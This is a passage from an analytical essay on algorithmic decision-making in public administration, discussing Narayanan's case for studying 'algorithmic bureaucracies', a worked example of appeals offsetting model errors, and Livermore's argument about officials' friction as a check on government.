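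One of his examples is COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Narayanan asks readers to suppose that the developer had made the two rates equal. People could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they haven't committed, or to a score that they can't challenge.

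Narayanan therefore wants researchers to study and design "algorithmic bureaucracies", in which people and software together set goals, make policies and decide individual cases. He starts with goals because software needs them specified in advance. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that administrators instead learn what they value by comparing actual policies and choosing between them. Someone who has to specify a goal for a model may therefore leave out things that officials would have considered. Narayanan thinks this happened in organ transplants, where algorithms have prioritised getting the most benefit from each organ over other ideas of who deserves one, with little public debate.

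The next level is policy, where he thinks researchers have tested models much more carefully than the choices around them. To study thresholds for detention, Stevenson and Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is a grave harm, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify it. Budgets also deserve more attention, because an agency might help more people by spending money on extra places than on a more accurate model.

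In individual cases, Narayanan wants explanations, appeals and officials with real discretion. Agencies and vendors resist these protections because they require staff, and agencies often bought the software to save staff time. He and a colleague have also found a pattern of vendors promising full automation and then, when errors appear, pointing to fine print that says a person must make the final decision.

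Narayanan allows that some protections may not need a person. He discusses a proposal for "street-level algorithms", which would explain decisions, correct wrong data, handle some appeals and pass unfamiliar cases to an official. In August 2025 he thought such systems were some way off, but software that can hold a conversation and act on documents has improved quickly since. If one worked, the bookkeeper might understand and influence her case better than she could in a five-minute interview with a Polish clerk, so the clerk's presence would be a poor guide to which procedure treated her better.

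### A flawed model in a good procedure

If appeals and explanations matter more than the properties of the model, a good procedure should be able to make up for a bad model. Suppose an employment office's model wrongly denies help to 100 people, 50 of them migrants. The office sends each of them a letter giving its reasons, hears every appeal and always corrects the error. Of the people who aren't migrants, 25 appeal, but only 5 of the migrants do, because the letters are in a language that many of them read poorly.

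The office corrects 5 errors for migrants and 25 for the others. Of the 70 people still wrongly refused, 45 are migrants. Narayanan is right that testing the model alone would miss this inequality, because the model made the same number of errors in each group and the inequality came from the procedure.

A better model would have helped too. If it had made only 40 errors, fewer people would have been wrongly refused, even without appeals. With 20 of those errors in each group and the same rates of appeal, the office would have corrected 12 and left 28. But people in an office without appeals would have had no way to get errors corrected, so having fewer errors doesn't make that office the more legitimate one.

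Appeals also catch only errors that people can recognise. The bookkeeper would notice that the office had recorded her last job wrongly, but not that the model underestimates the risk for everyone in her region, because her own file would look normal. The office could find such errors by reviewing similar files whenever an appeal succeeds, but it would then be examining the model after all.

A good procedure can't justify using a model that doesn't work at all. Narayanan discusses video hiring software that gave a candidate a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. He thinks employers demean people by making them perform for such a tool, even if no group does worse than another. If an agency used something equally unreliable and gave everyone an appeal, the officials hearing the appeals would be making the real decisions, and the first stage would only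 be an obstacle. So the quality of models still matters despite the argument against perfecting their fairness, and Narayanan doesn't claim otherwise.

### Officials who can resist

A procedure with explanations and appeals might still give a government too much power. Michael Livermore argues in *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that liberal democracies depend on friction. Officials argue with their superiors, judges block orders, and administrators delay policies they think are wrong. This resistance slows even elected governments, which Livermore thinks is good because it protects people from hasty or tyrannical decisions.

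Livermore reserves "algocracy" for algorithms that support real human institutions, and uses "algoarchy" for systems that have removed the places where people could resist. Keeping a person in the loop doesn't prevent algoarchy. Isolated workers who click "approve" provide only formal control, because they have nobody to argue with and no way to change an order.

Comparing the Polish clerks, who worked alone, with the American child protection workers, who discussed each family in teams, gives this distinction some support. But the two groups also had different tools and tasks, so the comparison can't show how much the discussion contributed.

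Livermore accepts that some decisions need less friction. Albania's government has announced that, to prevent corruption, an AI avatar will choose the suppliers for government contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year. Livermore thinks this may be defensible but sees a drawback. Officials can also use contracts to bring new communities into political life, and software may be unable to tell this from favouritism.

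The main difficulty is that officials can resist good policies as easily as bad ones. The Swiss caseworkers who ignored their tool were obstructing a government policy. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials in one ministry opposed another ministry's proposal to reclaim less money from parents, and this disagreement between people left the parents worse off.

Resistance inside the government also doesn't give the people affected a part in the decision, which Danaher's legitimacy premise requires. Some of Livermore's examples come closer, such as defence lawyers who use their knowledge of the system to help disadvantaged defendants. Over hundreds of cases, a lawyer can learn how a court uses its scores and raise the same fault in each. The bookkeeper has nobody like that at the employment office unless a union, a legal charity or an ombudsman takes up her case.
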